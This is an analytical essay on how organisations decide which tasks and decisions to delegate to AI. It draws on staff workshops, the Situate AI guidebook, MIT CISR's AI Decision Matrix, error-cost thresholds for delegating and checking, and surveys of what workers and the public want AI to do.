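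Organisations can put these questions to staff through surveys, interviews or existing forums. A survey reaches everyone cheaply and can be confidential, which matters when people are unsure whether they are allowed to use the tools they already rely on. However, people with no interest in AI are unlikely to fill it in. Interviews show in detail how AI fits into someone's working day, but they take so much time that the organisation may not get a reliable picture of its whole staff. Existing forums, such as department or union meetings, are a quick way to hear from different groups, though people may say only what they think the others will accept.

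The Arts Council surveyed its staff in the summer of 2024 and, as expected, most did not reply. *Responsible AI in Practice* (Murphy, 2025) reports that 254 of about 700 staff responded, and 110 of them used AI in their work. That is over 40% of those who replied, but the share of all staff could be anywhere from about 16%, if nobody else used AI, to more than 40%. The survey still showed that staff were using AI before their employer had taken a position on it.

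The organisation then sorts the answers into four groups: good practice, live risks, future opportunities and future challenges. At the council, an officer who uses a chatbot to turn official jargon into plain English would be an example of good practice. An officer who pastes the cleaner's bank statements into a free chatbot would be a live risk. Opportunities are areas where staff want to do more with AI, and challenges are their concerns. The organisation divides these concerns into those particular to it, those shared by its whole sector and those that affect society in general. This helps it see which concerns it can act on. A small charity can decide what happens to its members' records, for example, but can't do much about the future of employment.

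None of the eleven questions is about what problem the organisation wants to solve. The closest is about where AI could support people's work, which invites them to suggest uses. Murphy covers the problem in later guides. The *AI Pilot Project Management Template* has spaces for the problem and the measures of success, and *Delivering a Successful AI Pilot Project* starts with finding a genuine need. An organisation that stopped after the first worksheet could end up with a long list of uses and no goal. The Arts Council continued, and Murphy writes that it moved from asking how it would use AI to asking why. Its staff also firmly ruled out using AI to assess grant applications, which they felt required expert skill and human judgement.

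*How to develop organizational policies for using Gen AI* (2024), a guide from data.org, which promotes the use of data for social good, also starts with current practice. Leaders first review what AI policies usually cover, such as privacy, human review and energy use. They then hold a workshop for staff from different disciplines, or for everyone if the organisation is small. Participants explain how they use tools such as ChatGPT and how they check the results. They discuss what else they would like to try, what training they need, how AI could serve the organisation's mission, and what worries them. The group tries to agree on the main risks and starts to consider how to reduce them. Afterwards, the leaders write a short policy, ask for comments and decide who will keep it up to date.

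The question about checking is probably the most valuable, since managers can see that a letter is polished but not whether anyone checked it. The question about the mission is closer to a goal than anything in Murphy's first worksheet. But the workshop starts from the assumption that the organisation will use generative AI, and one of its stated aims is to win staff support for the eventual policy. Participants who think a proposed use is pointless can raise that as a concern, but the guide has no step where the group decides whether to go ahead.

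### Asking whether to build the system at all

In *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) set out a process for American public agencies that are considering a particular AI system, mainly to help them decide whether to build or adopt it at all. They argue that many public systems fail because of choices made before anyone writes code. One of their examples is a fraud detection system at Michigan's unemployment insurance agency. More than 90% of the cases it flagged were false, and the agency used it for over two years before finding this out.

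The researchers developed the guidebook between November 2022 and June 2023 with 32 people: seven agency leaders, seven developers or analysts, seven front-line workers and eleven advocates for people who use public services. Each participant suggested questions that an agency ought to discuss, then commented on those that others had suggested. This process produced 132 questions, of which 52 were about goals and intended use, 38 about social and legal matters, 18 about data and modelling, and 24 about how the agency would manage the system.

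An agency works through them in four stages:

1. A facilitator chooses one or more of the four topics and invites people with relevant knowledge.
2. The group meets to discuss a selection of questions, such as 19 of the 52 on goals. The facilitator notes disagreements and anything the group cannot answer yet.
3. The facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, the remaining tasks and the main counter-arguments. The group may meet again once it has more information.
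4. The agency publishes the report, invites comments at public meetings and online, and announces what it will do in response.

Some of the questions could stop a bad project early. One is what evidence there is that the problem exists and that technology could help. Another is what new problems the system would cause elsewhere if it worked perfectly. One developer described a project that would have caused such problems. Agency leaders had asked for a model to find fraud in cases nobody suspected, which the developer felt they saw as a "cool thing we could do". The model would have produced more referrals than the agency could investigate, many of them false, and each investigation would have intruded on somebody's life. The developer's team tried to talk the leaders out of it.

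Kawakami and colleagues first planned to require consensus before a project could proceed. Participants considered this impractical because staff had different values, and said the discussion should help people understand their disagreements. The final version records the counter-arguments instead. This is more realistic than data.org's aim of building consensus on risks, but leaders can still read the objections and go ahead anyway.

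The public has a weaker role than staff. One advocate complained that agencies often ask for feedback when "the tool is already created". The guidebook moves the discussion to before development starts, but this version is mainly for conversations among agency staff, and most outsiders would comment only on a finished recommendation. The researchers acknowledge that involving the public properly will need further work.

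The study also did not test whether agencies make better choices with the guidebook. The four agencies planned to try it out, and the *Situate AI Guidebook* website still labels version 1 a "work in progress". The researchers had contacted 19 agencies to find these four, so the participants were probably more interested in the subject than most. The study is good evidence of which questions such people think their agencies neglect.

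### MemberOrg's workshop

CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, has published a case study of a medium-sized non-profit membership organisation it calls MemberOrg. The organisation involved its staff after its first attempt to guide their use of AI went badly. In 2023 its legal team drew up guidelines on AI and shared them with senior leaders, without involving other employees. The case study describes this as a "panic response" to the spread of generative AI. The guidelines worked as a compliance checklist, with no examples of typical tasks, and left each employee to judge the risks to accuracy, confidentiality and intellectual property alone. MemberOrg provided no paid licences and had not officially built any AI tool into its processes.

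Many staff used AI anyway. In a survey designed by the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research body that worked with MemberOrg, two-thirds of the workforce said they used general-purpose AI tools in their daily work, mainly to look things up. A few had built their own agents to estimate fees or redirect emails. Others avoided AI because they were afraid of breaking the rules.

In September 2025 IFOW and a working group of five people, mostly senior leaders, held a half-day workshop. Half the workforce attended, from every team and level of seniority. Participants identified possible uses and their risks, criticised the guidelines and worked on what to do next. They clearly supported automating dull, repetitive tasks but rejected some uses because the benefit was too small to justify the energy, and others because AI's biases and mistakes made them too risky. CIPD does not name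 the rejected uses, though other organisations could learn more from a specific refusal than from the general principle.

Participants also raised problems that an estimate of time saved would leave out. Checking AI's work all day is monotonous, and people become less alert. Junior employees may not learn the basics if AI does the simple tasks and they have less contact with experienced colleagues. And if someone builds an agent and leaves without documenting it, the remaining staff may not know how that part of the work gets done.

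In an anonymous poll at the workshop, 47% of participants said that they referred to the guidelines. The case study treats this as confirmation that the guidelines were not fit for purpose, but some participants may not have used AI and so had no reason to consult them. If two-thirds used AI, as in the survey, and only they consulted the guidelines, then about seven in ten users did so. The participants' criticisms are better evidence. They found the guidelines abstract and subjective, and noticed that the guidelines left out environmental sustainability, one of MemberOrg's core values.

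After the workshop, the working group decided on several steps:

- Microsoft Copilot would become the approved tool, with a paid licence for every employee.
- Staff would map where Copilot fits into their existing work.
- Everyone would receive training, and weekly drop-in sessions would let people experiment and solve problems together.
- A checklist for new uses would cover their effects on jobs, compliance with policy and ethical risks.
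- Employees would comment on a revised version of the guidelines.
- The working group would become a permanent forum for decisions about AI.

MemberOrg also hopes in future to change its processes only with the agreement of everyone affected, which would give staff far more power than consultation does.

The plan describes the tool and who will have it more clearly than what should improve. Mapping where Copilot fits also starts from the product. Kawakami and colleagues warn against choosing a system before working out how it fits people's work. One member of the working group noticed that they were now scheduling tasks for the following week that they would once have put off until the next quarter, and that colleagues might soon face the same expectations. If nobody decides what the saved time is for, it may fill up with more work.

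The MemberOrg case shows that an organisation can get half its workforce into a room for half a day, and that they can raise issues the legal team's document had missed. It cannot show that the workshop improved anyone's work, because the case study contains no measurements from before and after. IFOW also helped to run the workshop, and facilitators have an interest in a good outcome. IFOW's *'A People Challenge, Not a Tech One'* (2026) concludes from the whole series of case studies that success depends on people as well as technology, but MemberOrg is one of those cases, so this conclusion is not independent support.

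The setting was favourable too. CIPD reports that the seven organisations in the project came from its own member network. MemberOrg already had an employee forum and a culture of giving people a lot of freedom in their work. Staff who fear for their jobs might not tell a room of managers which tasks a machine could do. Repeating the survey a year later, with figures on workload and on one or two services to members, would give much better evidence of whether the process worked.

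### Whether to set goals or experiment first

MemberOrg's staff were experimenting long before the organisation discussed what it wanted from AI. One objection to this order is that teams that have invested in an idea may be reluctant to consider alternatives, as Kawakami and colleagues note. Another is that improvements are harder to measure. If the council doesn't record callers' waiting times before it introduces AI, it will struggle to show later that they have fallen, and may end up counting log-ins because those are the figures it has.

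The case for experimenting first is that people can't set sensible goals for a tool they don't understand. AI also changes quickly, so a list of goals from last year may leave out things that are now easy. At MemberOrg, an employee who prepared fee estimates every week thought of an agent that estimates fees, an idea a senior manager might never have had. Some of the agency staff who helped with the Situate guidebook expected their idea of a system's purpose to change as they learned what was technically possible, and wanted to return to the questions throughout a project.

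Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of experiment. Learning for Sustainability's *Developing an organisational AI policy*, a set of questions for small organisations, distinguishes mistakes that fall mainly on the person using AI from those that fall on someone else. This distinction is enough to decide which experiments can start without a goal. An officer can try a chatbot for planning the week's work without a goal from the council, because a bad plan mostly wastes the officer's own time. Trying it on the cleaner's application requires a goal first, because a mistake could harm the cleaner.

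Organisations can also test a riskier use without putting anyone at risk. In September 2024 the Arts Council began five small pilots, including one that flagged grant applications that might be ineligible. Staff did every task as usual while AI repeated it for research, and nobody used the AI's output in live work. Murphy reports that the organisation was considering two of the five for actual use, one that wrote questions for job candidates and one that produced case studies of funded projects. A trial like this costs extra because it saves no work while it lasts, and it can't show how staff would behave if they came to rely on the system. But it lets an organisation learn what AI can do before committing to use it.

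On balance, organisations should let staff experiment freely where mistakes affect only themselves, and set a goal before a use affects other people or costs much money. Staff can find uses for AI by experimenting, but they rarely learn what the organisation should aim for. The council's officers could discover in a week that AI drafts decent emails, but this wouldn't tell them whether the council should use the time saved to answer the phone, visit applicants or cut posts.

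### Conflicts that a worksheet cannot settle

The choice between visits and job cuts involves a conflict of interests, which critics say guided processes handle badly. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, analysed 27 toolkits for AI ethics, 16 of them from technology companies. They found that most treat ethics as technical work for individual developers and data scientists, even when the same toolkits describe fairness as a social problem. Many recommend involving affected people but give little guidance on how to do so or how to deal with differences in power.

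Wong and colleagues also found that the toolkits usually rely on individual reflection or team conversation to produce better designs. One set of cards recommends that every team member feel able to call a pause if something seems wrong. But a junior developer who does this may annoy a manager with a deadline, and the cards offer the developer no protection. Only one of the 27 toolkits included resources for workers who want to organise for more influence. The researchers recommend that toolkits support non-technical work, help people from different backgrounds take part, and treat ethics as a matter for collective action.

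They chose the toolkits for variety from a search in 2021, so their results are weak evidence of how common these faults are today. They also studied the documents rather than how people use them, and a good facilitator may do things that a worksheet leaves out. Still, the criticism fits MemberOrg's first guidelines, which left each employee to deal alone with a problem that the organisation should have solved. It also partly applies to Murphy's worksheet, which includes union meetings as a place to collect opinions but has no procedure for when the union objects.

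Several newer toolkits respond to such criticism. The Situate guidebook brings managers, developers and front-line staff together. Its designers, Kawakami and colleagues, asked front-line workers what would help them speak up. One suggested that front-line workers first meet on their own and bring written concerns to the joint meeting, because many social workers avoid confrontation. The same person wanted attendance to be compulsory, because busy staff would otherwise stay away and the volunteers might not be typical. Kawakami and colleagues accept that the guidebook's first version does not yet deal adequately with differences in power.

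*A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit for developers who have to comply with the EU's AI Act. British academics and an Italian technology company built it together because they thought that academic toolkits were often too abstract and industry ones too close to box-ticking. The toolkit treats ethics as a shared process in which different people take on different tasks. The academics also proposed guidance on complaint procedures for people affected by a system, which let outsiders object without being invited to a workshop. But the toolkit's main users are product managers, who normally answer to the company rather than to the people who complain.

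*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit for designers who are first thinking up a product. The toolkit includes a library of things AI can do, 24 cards about values and harms, and a map on which designers place conflicting values side by side. Thirty designers tried a first version on a separate website. They liked the content but found the website detached from their normal work and hard to use together. The researchers then moved the toolkit to FigJam, a shared online whiteboard, and studied twelve designers using it. These designers found it clear and said that it helped them to anticipate harms, but the study did not examine whether their eventual products were better.

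That toolkit makes conflicts between values easier to see, and a designer can resolve some of these alone, for example by giving up a little convenience for more privacy. But conflicts between groups of people can persist even when both sides understand each other. For example, the council's finance director may want to cut two posts while the grants officers want to spend the time saved visiting applicants. A workshop can bring that disagreement into the open before the council buys anything. The council's leaders then have to choose and give their reasons, or negotiate with the officers as Telekom does with its works council.

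## Sorting tasks by risk, ambiguity and preference

Once the council has agreed on a goal, such as answering grant applications within a week, it still has to choose how far to delegate each task and decision. A small grants team may have thirty of these, from checking addresses to rejecting applicants, and can't hold a workshop on each one, so it needs a quicker way to sort them.

### The AI Decision Matrix

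Sebastian and colleagues published the AI Decision Matrix in June 2026 at MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR), which studies how companies use technology. The matrix sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. A decision is ambiguous when data doesn't clearly determine the answer. Whether an applicant lives in the area has little ambiguity, because an address settles it. Whether she is in hardship is more ambiguous, because two sensible officers could read the same bank statements differently. Risk is how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. A low-risk mistake does little damage and can be reversed, while a high-risk one has a significant financial, operational or reputational impact and is often harder to undo.

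Together, these properties produce four types of decision. Sebastian and colleagues recommend a different split between people and AI for each type.

| Type of decision | Framing | Acting | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (low ambiguity, low risk) | People write the rules in advance | AI | AI, while a person monitors patterns |
| Consequential (low ambiguity, high risk) | Leaders set the limits and the risk they will accept | AI, while people monitor it and handle exceptions | A named person who owns the risk |
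| Exploratory (high ambiguity, low risk) | People and AI together | AI, while people monitor it | The people who use the AI |
| Strategic (high ambiguity, high risk) | Senior executives | People, with support from AI | Senior executives |

Framing includes setting the constraints and deciding what counts as success, acting includes gathering information and weighing options, and learning includes answering for the results.

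The degree of delegation mostly describes how much of the acting AI does, and an organisation can delegate that while keeping the other parts of a decision. The council could let AI make payments in clear cases while an officer defines what counts as clear and checks each month who missed out. With routine decisions, though, AI also does most of the learning. That is reasonable for a marketing list, but dangerous when a decision has been wrongly classified as routine. Australia's robodebt scheme would have looked routine to anyone who thought averaging incomes was simple arithmetic.

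### How One New Zealand sorts its decisions

The telecommunications company One New Zealand uses AI for a task of each type. Choosing which customers should receive a marketing campaign is routine. An agent turns a marketer's request into a database query, which has cut the time it takes to create an audience by 60%. Marketing teams still review each audience before a launch, but may give the agent more freedom as they gain confidence in it. Suggesting campaign ideas is exploratory. Staff pick the ideas that suit the brand and its customers, so a bad suggestion does little harm.

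The consequential decisions include whether an agent may act for a customer, such as by upgrading a plan or opening a support ticket. Agents resolve more than 60% of customer questions in the company's app. According to Sebastian and colleagues, the company concluded that having a person answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving the results.

Balancing demand and capacity in the phone network is a strategic decision. Fifteen agents analyse network data, other agents coordinate them, and a supervisor agent recommends how to manage power use. People make the decision because it involves trade-offs between reliability, customer experience, cost and infrastructure. However, the company has gradually introduced more "closed-loop" automation in the network, which generally means a system acts on its own readings without waiting for a person. A strategic decision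 can therefore include tasks that AI carries out alone.

One New Zealand's leaders also decided in advance what risk they would accept. One of their absolute rules was that the company could never get a price wrong for a customer, and they use it to work out which customer interactions AI can handle and which need a person. Price suits such a rule because anyone can check whether a price is correct. A rule never to treat a customer unfairly would be much harder to apply. But involving a person doesn't guarantee a correct price either, since staff misquote prices too. The safest design is probably to have both the AI agent and the employee copy the price from the official list instead of working it out themselves.

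### The evidence for the matrix

Sebastian and colleagues based the matrix on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine global companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law. They did not interview front-line staff or customers, and One New Zealand approved some of the material about itself. The company's figures measure speed and volume, not whether an agent that "resolves" 60% of questions answers them correctly.

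Nobody has tested whether companies that use the matrix make better decisions. MIT CISR's *Decision Rights, Autonomy, and Value in the Agentic AI Enterprise*, which describes the centre's next study, acknowledges that evidence on how to divide decisions between people and agents "is limited". The new study is meant to include evidence on performance, but this too will come from interviews with executives. For now, the matrix clearly describes how some senior managers think about delegation.

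Its definition of risk also reflects their position. It lists financial, operational and reputational damage, and its diagram describes consequential decisions as those affecting many people or significant resources. Refusing the cleaner £400 for a cooker affects one household and hardly any of the council's money. A busy manager could call that low-risk, decide that her bank statements make the answer clear, and so let AI refuse her as a matter of routine. Sebastian and colleagues do want companies to be explicit about who bears the consequences, but the matrix has no separate place to record this. The council could rate the risk twice, once for itself and once for the applicant, and use the higher rating.

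The matrix also leaves out how often people get the same decision wrong. High stakes are a reason to choose whoever makes fewer mistakes, which might be the AI.

### A threshold for delegating

A simple calculation can include both error rates. Suppose AI gets a proportion *a* of cases wrong and a person gets a proportion *h* wrong. Each error costs *L*, and delegating saves *s* per case in staff time and other running costs. Over many cases, the AI's errors cost an average of *a* × *L* per case and the person's cost *h* × *L*. Delegating therefore adds (*a* − *h*) × *L* in errors and saves *s*, so it is worthwhile when:

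(*a* − *h*) × *L* < *s*

In an invented example, AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a person is wrong in 1%, and delegating to AI saves a council £4 per case. If an error costs £100, delegating adds an average of £1 per case in errors, which is less than the £4 saved, so the council should delegate. If an error costs £1,000, delegating adds £10 per case, so the council should not. The two options cost the same when an error costs £400.

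On these numbers, the council's plan to let AI pay clear cases up to £200 looks sensible, because a payment to the wrong person would cost at most about £200, which is below the threshold. Refusals need a separate calculation because a wrong refusal does a different kind of harm.

If the AI makes fewer errors than the person, the left side of the formula is negative and the council should delegate no matter how high the stakes are. A current model may well add up three months of bank statements more accurately than a tired officer does. The argument for keeping a person then has to rest on something the formula leaves out.

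### When it pays to check the AI's work

The council could also delegate the decision and have an officer check the result. If the officer catches a share *q* of the AI's errors, checking prevents an average loss of *q* × *a* × *L* per case. Checking is worthwhile when this amount exceeds the cost of checking a case.

Suppose a check costs £3 and catches 60% of errors. The 60% is also invented, and the real rate would have to be found by experiment. If an error costs £100, checking prevents £1.20 of losses per case, which is less than the check costs. If an error costs £1,000, checking prevents £12 and is worth doing. The table shows the result per case compared with having a person decide.

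| Cost of an error | AI alone | AI with a check |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | Saves £3 | Saves £1.20 |
| £1,000 | Loses £6 | Saves £3 |

With the larger loss, delegating with a check is better than using either AI or a person alone, provided the reviewer is good. If the officer catches only 20% of errors, checking still prevents £4 of losses for £3, but the council would be £5 worse off per case than if a person decided. A manager who only compares the check's cost with the losses it prevents could miss that having a person decide would be better.

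A fixed cost per check is also a simplification, because a longer check finds more errors but makes other applicants wait. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes both effects in a model of review. Let π be the chance that a draft is wrong, *r* the minutes spent checking it, *K* the loss if an error escapes, and θ the cost of taking one minute of the reviewer's time away from the queue. The total cost to minimise is:

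θ*r* + *K*π*e*^(−κ*r*)

The value of κ sets how quickly checking finds errors. At κ = 0.5, each minute of checking catches about 40% of the remaining errors. If a minute of the officer's time costs £1 and 2% of drafts are wrong, the best check lasts about 4.6 minutes when an error costs £1,000. When an error costs £100, even one minute isn't worth it. But if something in a particular draft suggests a 10% chance of error, the officer should spend about 3.2 minutes on it even at £100. Giving every draft the same two minutes is therefore wasteful.

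As the queue grows, each minute becomes more valuable, so it is best to spend less time on each check. Some hurried checking is therefore a sensible response to a backlog, but a council with too few officers will let more errors through. The model also includes errors that no amount of checking would find.

### Whose costs the threshold counts

A council may do this calculation for a whole service, but individual officers often decide whether to use AI and how carefully to check its work. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) modelled a worker who can do a task alone, delegate it, or delegate it and check the result. The worker weighs success, failure and effort, then chooses the best option. The employer has its own gains and losses from the same task, and in the paper's worked example its loss from a failure is twice the worker's.

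With the earlier numbers, suppose an error costs the council £600. Delegating without a check adds £6 per case in errors and saves only £4, so the council would prefer the officer to decide. But if the officer bears only half of the added loss, or £3, and gets the full £4 saving as a lighter workload, delegating looks worthwhile to them. The officer chooses differently because their costs differ from the council's, not because they are lazy or fooled by the machine.

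Huang and colleagues also found that, in their basic model, a worker whose checking skills change slightly may switch from doing every case to delegating every case, because whatever makes it worthwhile to delegate one case makes it worthwhile to delegate all similar cases. A better AI system can leave the employer worse off with some workers, because they respond by delegating too much. These are mathematical results, and real officers probably change their habits more gradually. The results still suggest that training people to check, and giving them credit for the errors they catch, may matter as much as buying a more accurate system.

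### Where the threshold fails

The council rarely knows the error rates. If it tests the AI on 100 old applications and finds no errors, the true rate could still be 2%, since a system with that rate would make no errors in such a test about 13% of the time. To distinguish reliably between a 2% error rate for the AI and a 1% rate for people, it would have to check more than 2,000 cases decided by each. If the AI's true rate is 1.2%, the threshold rises from £400 to £2,000, and at 3% it falls to £200.

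Ambiguity makes errors harder to count, because somebody has to know the right answers and experienced officers may disagree about whether a family is in hardship. If they disagree about one case in ten, a difference of one percentage point between the error rates of AI and people means little. The formula therefore works best for decisions with little ambiguity. An average error rate can also hide higher rates for some groups of applicants.

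Another assumption is that total harm equals the number of errors multiplied by *L*. Twenty unrelated errors a month are a nuisance, but staff can correct them one at a time. If a system instead makes 240 errors in one week because it misreads a new type of payslip, the yearly total is the same, but the appeals may overwhelm the office while families wait. However, staff may be able to correct all 240 together once they find the cause. Linked errors also occur without AI. According to the Commerce Commission's *Alpine Energy issued with formal warning* (2025), an accounting error led a New Zealand electricity company to overcharge its customers by NZ$16.9 million.

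With agents, one error can also cause the next. An agent that records the wrong income may then calculate the wrong grant and send the wrong letter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a model in which each unchecked action does more harm as the share of unchecked actions rises. If errors did not spread, the best policy would be to check either everything or nothing, depending on whether the harm from an action exceeded the cost of checking it. If they do spread, checking some actions can be best even when a single check costs more than the harm it is likely to prevent. In one example, the harm from an action is a third of the cost of checking it, and the best policy is to check about a fifth of the actions. The model is conceptual and not estimated from data, but it suggests putting checks where later actions depend on earlier ones, such as after the agent records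 an income.

Irreversible harm is a problem for this method. The formula balances rare large losses against frequent small savings, which makes sense if the organisation can make up for the losses. The council can pay a wrongly refused grant a month late with an apology. But if a family loses its home in the meantime, saving £4 on each of a thousand other cases doesn't compensate them. The organisation can set *L* very high, but enough small savings can still outweigh any finite figure. A fixed limit on what AI may do is often clearer.

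One New Zealand's rule about prices is such a limit, but a wrong price is fairly easy to refund, and telecommunications companies can do worse harm. The Commerce Commission's *One NZ ordered to pay $1.1 million for breaching 111 obligations* (2025) describes a case, again unrelated to AI, in which the company admitted ten breaches of a code meant to ensure that vulnerable people can still make emergency calls during a power cut. The company may well have other absolute rules that Sebastian and colleagues do not mention, but a rule about prices alone would not protect these customers.

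The emergency calls also show why it matters whose losses go into *L*. If the council wrongly refuses the cleaner, it saves £400, while she faces weeks of cold food or takeaways and perhaps a high-interest loan. If the council counted only its own costs, an AI system that refused too many people would look like a very good investment. A company that mistreats its customers may lose them to a competitor, but the cleaner cannot apply to another council. *L* therefore has to include her losses, even though the council does not bear them and must estimate them.

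### What people said they would delegate in 2019

None of these calculations includes which tasks people want to keep doing themselves. Lubars and Tan (2019) made an early attempt to measure this in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*. They expected four factors to matter: a person's motivation to do the task, its difficulty, the risk of failure, and trust in the AI. They collected 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to reading a child a bedtime story, and surveyed American workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person rated one task and chose one of four arrangements: no AI, a person leading with help from AI, AI leading with help from a person, or full automation.

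On average, people did not prefer full automation for any of the 100 tasks. The most popular choice was for a person to lead with help from AI. Trust in the AI's ability correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, at 0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking someone else to do it. Neither risk nor motivation had a statistically significant link after correction for multiple comparisons, though motivation seems to explain some individual answers. People wanted to keep more control over a bedtime story than over scheduling an important business meeting, even though they thought the meeting was riskier.

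The finding about full automation is weaker than it sounds. Most tasks had only five ratings in each version of the survey, and a task counted as fully automatable only if its average was at least 3.5 out of 4, so at least three of the five people had to choose full automation and the other two had to come close. Respondents agreed so little that few tasks could have met that standard. The survey also predates modern language models, so its respondents were imagining much weaker systems. It is now mainly useful as a record of the questions researchers began with.

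### What workers want AI to do

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 about the computer tasks in their own jobs, 844 in total. Before rating a task, workers considered whether they enjoyed it and whether they worried about losing their job. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would want AI to do the task if it could do it completely. Fifty-two AI experts rated what AI could do at the time.

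Workers' average rating of how much they wanted automation was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and about 6% averaged 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed or whose loss might threaten their jobs. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above the midpoint. Several workers in these fields said they would accept help with organising their work but wanted to create the content themselves.

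Workers' desire to hand over tasks correlated only weakly (0.17) with the experts' ratings of what AI could do. Shao and colleagues use the two measures to sort tasks into four zones. Tasks that AI can do and workers want to hand over are in the "green light" zone. Tasks that AI can do but workers want to keep are in the "red light" zone, where the researchers advise caution. An organisation that looked only at capability would treat these two zones alike. Tasks that workers want to hand over but AI can't yet do are opportunities for research, and the rest have low priority.

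The study also reports that workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks. This is hard to interpret because workers were asked how much collaboration with the AI "would be needed to complete this task effectively", not how involved they would like to be. Some of the gap may therefore be a disagreement about what AI can do, which the experts probably knew more about.

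The experts' ratings are also nearly two years old, and AI agents have improved greatly since then. Many tasks in the research zone have probably moved to the green zone, and many low-priority tasks to the red zone. The workers' ratings may be less outdated, because an illustrator's wish to draw doesn't depend on how good the software is. But the researchers warn that some workers may have hidden their real views for fear of losing their jobs or being monitored.

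### What people want AI to do for them

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, extended the question to other areas of life. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey had 45 scenarios in nine areas, including travel, health, money and creative work. Each person rated one randomly chosen scenario from each area, giving 2,601 ratings in total.

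Overall, people wanted AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of ratings, none of it in 16.0%, and part of it in the rest. On average, they wanted the most AI involvement in travel and communication and the least in mental health. The averages sometimes concealed disagreement. In personal finance, 17.0% wanted AI to do everything and 18.7% wanted it to do nothing.

Trust was again the strongest predictor. For each extra point of trust in the AI on a five-point scale, people wanted almost half a point more automation. They also wanted more if they expected to save money or had used AI for that task before, and less if they feared life would become less fulfilling. Privacy concerns made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for these other factors. Because these findings come from a single survey, they cannot show that trust causes people to delegate. Wanting to avoid a chore may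 instead lead people to trust the AI.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude from written answers that participants favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps control of important decisions. One participant wanted AI to find an appointment but ask before confirming it. This resembles the third degree of delegation, where AI acts after approval. But only 8.8% of usable answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a final say. Other participants may have taken that for granted, since the question asked only how they wanted AI to do the task. The answers are therefore clearer evidence that participants want help than that they want approval steps.

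The participants knew more about AI than most people and liked it more, and they were judging hypothetical situations. Nearly all the scenarios also concerned their own affairs, such as booking a holiday, where the person who delegates to AI gains the free time and suffers if the hotel is wrong. The cleaner has neither chosen the council's system nor gained from its savings, so these results are weak evidence of how she would want it to treat her.

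One NZ's *The Trust Imperative* (2026), a customer survey of 1,001 New Zealanders on how organisations use AI, comes closer to her position. Of those surveyed, 68% said a clear option to talk to a person would make them more comfortable with AI in customer service. Only around a quarter were comfortable with AI in healthcare, and under a third in banking. Frequent users still trusted organisations' use of AI more than other people did, but their trust had fallen most over the past year. One NZ sells services involving AI, though the results aren't especially favourable to the company.

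### Whether preference should count as a reason

An organisation might reasonably ignore much of this, because preferences depend heavily on trust, and trust is partly a guess about how well the AI works. If officers refuse to delegate income calculations because they expect mistakes, the council can count the mistakes. Treating the officers' distrust as a further objection would then count the same worry twice. Their distrust may also be out of date, or justified only for a product they tried two years ago.

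Staff preferences can also burden the people they serve. An officer may enjoy writing long, thoughtful letters to applicants, but if AI could send a good letter the same day, applicants are waiting longer only because the officer enjoys the work. Staff may also say a task needs the human touch because they fear for their jobs. The fear is legitimate, but the council should deal with it openly, through retraining or a promise about redundancies, rather than keep everyone waiting to avoid the subject.

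The opposite case is that work takes up much of people's lives, so if AI takes the tasks they enjoy and leaves them to check its output all day, they have lost something real even if every output is correct. Economists routinely count a pleasant job as part of what an employee receives, so it is reasonable to include it when calculating the savings from delegation. Preferences also matter for practical reasons. Shao and colleagues expect resistance where an organisation automates tasks workers want to keep, and officers who resent a system may avoid it or stop caring whether it is right.

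Applicants' preferences should count even more, because a public service exists for them. If the cleaner finds it humiliating to explain her finances to a chatbot, or is relieved not to explain them to a person, that affects the quality of the service, whatever the AI's error rate. Some people go further and argue that it is morally wrong to delegate certain decisions. Organisations would need to address that argument even if every survey found that people didn't mind.

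The most useful distinction is between preferences that are predictions and preferences about the activity itself. Someone who says "I don't want AI to do this because it will get it wrong" is making a prediction, which the organisation should test. A test of accuracy wouldn't answer someone who says "I don't want AI to do this because talking to applicants is why I took the job." Preferences of this second kind should count, but the preferences of whoever bears the consequences should count for more. An officer's wish to keep a task could settle the matter when AI would save a few minutes, but not when keeping it would make families wait another month.

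The surveys also suggest that organisations should be careful about relying on average preferences. When some people want AI to do everything and others want it to do nothing, a policy in the middle may please neither group. The council could let each applicant choose between an immediate automated answer, given only if the answer is yes, and a conversation with an officer. It would then not have to guess which the cleaner prefers. This would cost more than a single process, and the council would have to keep the queue for officers short enough to give applicants a real choice.

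## Arguments for never delegating a decision

Suppose two grants officers both refuse to let AI turn down applicants such as a cleaner with irregular pay. One has seen the software misread that kind of income. The other believes that a person in hardship deserves an answer from another person. Fixing the software would resolve the first officer's objection but not the second's.

### "Not yet" and "never"

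The objection that a system isn't good enough to make a decision is a "not yet" objection, because it wouldn't apply to a better system. An objection is a "never" objection if it would still apply to a system that made fewer mistakes than the best officer, explained its answers and cost almost nothing.

Many alarming stories about AI are reasons to delay delegating a decision, but not to rule it out permanently. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one person took the trouble to look into it. That is a good reason to want a person involved, but a more accurate check would also have cleared her.

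Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that deciding about people takes moral and emotional judgement, which algorithms can't yet supply and perhaps never will. Even if they never do, this is an objection to what algorithms can do, so it would no longer apply to one that could supply that judgement.

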